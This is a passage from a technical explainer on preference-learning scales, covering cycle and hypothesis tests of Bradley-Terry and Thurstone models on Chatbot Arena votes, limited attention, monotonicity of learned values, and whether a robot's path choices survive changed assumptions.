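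A scale can still be useful when real data fail the cycle test. Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The best-fitting single scale left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, measured by the weighted sum of squares. Chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and at least 4.2% only about 8 times in 1,000. But using a single scale lost only about 0.003 bits per vote, and less than half of that loss remained after allowing for chance. The evidence against a single scale was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

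### A formal test of Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that works for many link functions, including those of Thurstone and Bradley-Terry. It has three steps:

1. Split the comparisons of each pair in half, and fit the model to the first half.
2. Use the second half to estimate the total squared difference between the true win rates and the model's predictions.
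3. Simulate many data sets in which the model is true, and reject the model if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The second step needs a correction because random variation makes the square of an observed win rate too large on average. To remove this bias, Makur and Singh replace 0.7² = 0.49 with (7 × 6)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.47 for an item that wins 7 comparisons out of 10.

If each pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest typical discrepancy in win rates that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Halving it therefore takes four times as many comparisons of each pair. The proofs rely on splitting the data, but in a simulation, a version that used all the data for both steps made fewer errors.

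Makur and Singh applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the most frequently compared language models and gradually adding others. They repeated it on many random splits of the data. With small groups of models, the test rejected each link function in only about 10% of the splits. With 21 models, the rate rose to about 60%. Basketball results for 12 NBA teams fitted both link functions over a few seasons but not over longer periods. They take this as a sign that one strength per team is not enough over many years.

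That is plausible, since teams change their players, but longer periods also contain more games, which makes the test more sensitive to any flaw. The test also treats "A first, B second" separately from "B first, A second", so a home advantage or a habit of favouring the first answer on the screen could cause a rejection. After a rejection, researchers should check which pairs deviate most before giving up on a scale.

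### What a fit means when the model is false

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces a scale even when the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, averaged over the comparisons in the data.

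In the three-state example, the owner prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. If each pair is equally common, the closest model predicts 60%, 60% and 70%, and puts A 0.83 above C. If she compares A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the gap shrinks to 0.47, even though her judgments haven't changed. Refitting the scale with different weights on the pairs can reveal this problem. If the model is correct, the values would stay the same apart from sampling error.

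Learned values can settle down as data accumulate even when the model is false, so their stability is not evidence that the model is true. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of judgments with the same closest Bradley-Terry model, but only one set followed it exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets produced learned values close to that model's values. But the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 when it was false.

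Xing studies limited attention as a reason for the model to be false. A comparison may be close to 50–50 because two items are nearly equal, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one item over another are

η + β × (difference in considered value).

An item's considered value is the value a judge would give it after taking everything relevant into account. β is the attention the judge pays to the pair being compared, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. The table shows Xing's example of three items with considered values of 2, 1 and 0 and no default tendencies.

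| Comparison | Considered difference | Attention | Log odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Most judges favour the better item in every pair, but if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. Comparisons with C raise B's average because judges easily notice a difference between B and C.

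The cycle test would detect this case, because the log odds add up to 2 instead of zero, but it would miss a default tendency attached to individual items. If judges favour confident-sounding answers by a fixed amount for each answer, the log odds around every cycle still add up to zero, and the scale measures quality plus confidence.

Xing also proves that win rates can't separate considered value from attention and default tendencies without further restrictions. For example, a win rate of 60% means log odds of about 0.4. With no default tendency, this could come from a difference in considered value of 0.4 with an attention of 1, or a difference of 4 with an attention of 0.1. It could also come from a difference of −1 with an attention of 1 and a default tendency of 1.4, in which case the judge usually picks the item with the lower considered value.

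If researchers can rule out default tendencies but not differences in attention, any values that agree with the majorities fit the data, given suitable levels of attention. Researchers can then learn only the order of the values from win rates, not their spacing, just as with flawless comparisons.

Researchers can look for hidden differences by giving judges more time or help on a random sample of pairs. If the win rates move away from 50%, the original judgments missed a difference. Response times may also reveal hidden differences. In an experiment on the angles of tilted bars, which Xing reanalysed, a choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

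High predictive accuracy doesn't show that a model has captured how people decide. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Some people considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. A model that raises a patient's priority for each dependent could predict most of these people's choices and still be wrong when one patient has one dependent and another has four.

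### The response to a new comparison

If someone tells a robot that A has more of a concept than B, A's value should rise and B's should fall. Many learning methods don't guarantee this, as *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple linear model.

In a version of their example, a robot estimates the risk of carrying a tray by multiplying the number of open cups by 0.5. Tray A has one cup, for a value of 0.5, and tray B has two, for a value of 1. Tray C has no cups but holds a vase, which gives it a value of 0.4. The owner judges A to be riskier than B because A's cup is fuller. The robot has no input for fullness, so it can fit this answer better only by lowering the weight on cups, say to 0.3. A's value then drops to 0.3, below C's, although the owner has just said that A is riskier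 than the robot estimated and has not mentioned C.

The difference between A and B did move in the right direction, from −0.5 to −0.3. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove this weaker guarantee for a broad class of methods in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, at least when the new comparison has a small weight and training has reached a well-defined minimum. Individual values can still move the wrong way. When they trained six versions of the Llama language model on AI-generated preferences between responses, some training steps lowered the preferred response's score, and some raised the rejected response's score.

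The ordinary Bradley-Terry model guarantees the right response if each item has its own value and a prior pulls the values towards zero. However, it gives a value of zero to any item nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if an item's value is the sum of a value for its category and a value of its own, such as one for a video's channel and one for the video itself. This model can use comparisons of some videos to estimate the values of others from the same channel, and in simulations it needed far fewer comparisons than the ordinary model for the same accuracy. With randomly generated features, the guarantee became unlikely when items greatly outnumbered features. That is a discouraging sign for a robot arm with 27 coordinates and thousands of positions, although the theory covers only linear models.

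To run the test, the owner can add one comparison, refit the scale, and see how A and B have moved relative to several states that weren't in the comparison. She needs these reference states because the scale's zero is arbitrary and FERL rescales its output after each pass through the data.

A failed test doesn't always mean the scale is wrong. If the robot really had overestimated the risk of open cups, lowering the value of both trays would be reasonable. In the tray example, the failure comes from a missing input, so it makes sense to ask the owner why she gave her answer. Fageot and colleagues also worry that people may start giving tactical answers if they see their honest ones backfire.

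### Whether the decision survives other assumptions

Even if a scale passes all these tests, its spacing may still depend on the assumptions used to fit it. The last test is to change those assumptions and check whether the robot would still make the same decision.

When a scale is fitted to win rates, the link function is the first thing to vary. Suppose one detour reduces the concept in a single step with a win rate of 99%, and another reduces it in four equal steps with win rates of 75% each. The single step equals 4.2 of the smaller steps in the Bradley-Terry model, so the first detour is better. It equals only 3.4 in the Thurstone model, which makes the second detour better. The owner could resolve this disagreement by comparing intermediate states within the large step.

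With traces, changing the link function may reveal nothing. Suppose a robot has learned the five-state trace with a strong squared penalty, which gives the values 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. It must choose between a path with one second at B and one at E, and a path with two seconds at C. The table shows each path's total after various changes.

| Change | B then E | C twice | Path with the lower total |
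|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.00 | B then E |
| Thurstone link instead of Bradley-Terry | 0.75 | 1.00 | B then E |
| Owner pauses at D, so the robot records it four times | 0.86 | 1.43 | B then E |
| Owner pauses at B, so the robot records it four times | 0.64 | 0.57 | C twice |
| Square root of every value | 0.87 | 1.41 | B then E |
| Square of every value | 0.56 | 0.50 | C twice |

The new link function doesn't change the spacing, because the spacing came from the ranks and the penalty. The speed of the movement does affect it. The robot can test this without new traces by dropping or repeating some of the recorded positions and retraining.

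Some monotone transformation will reverse almost any decision that depends on spacing, so it is more useful to ask how strong that transformation must be. Here, raising every value to a power reverses the choice once the power exceeds 1.71. Whether a distortion that strong is plausible is a matter of judgment, as in the dispute over happiness scales.

The calculation also shows that B then E has the lower total exactly when the gap from B to C is smaller than the gap from C to E. The owner can compare those two gaps directly when asked, and if she is right, her answer determines which path to choose, even if the rest of the scale is still unknown.
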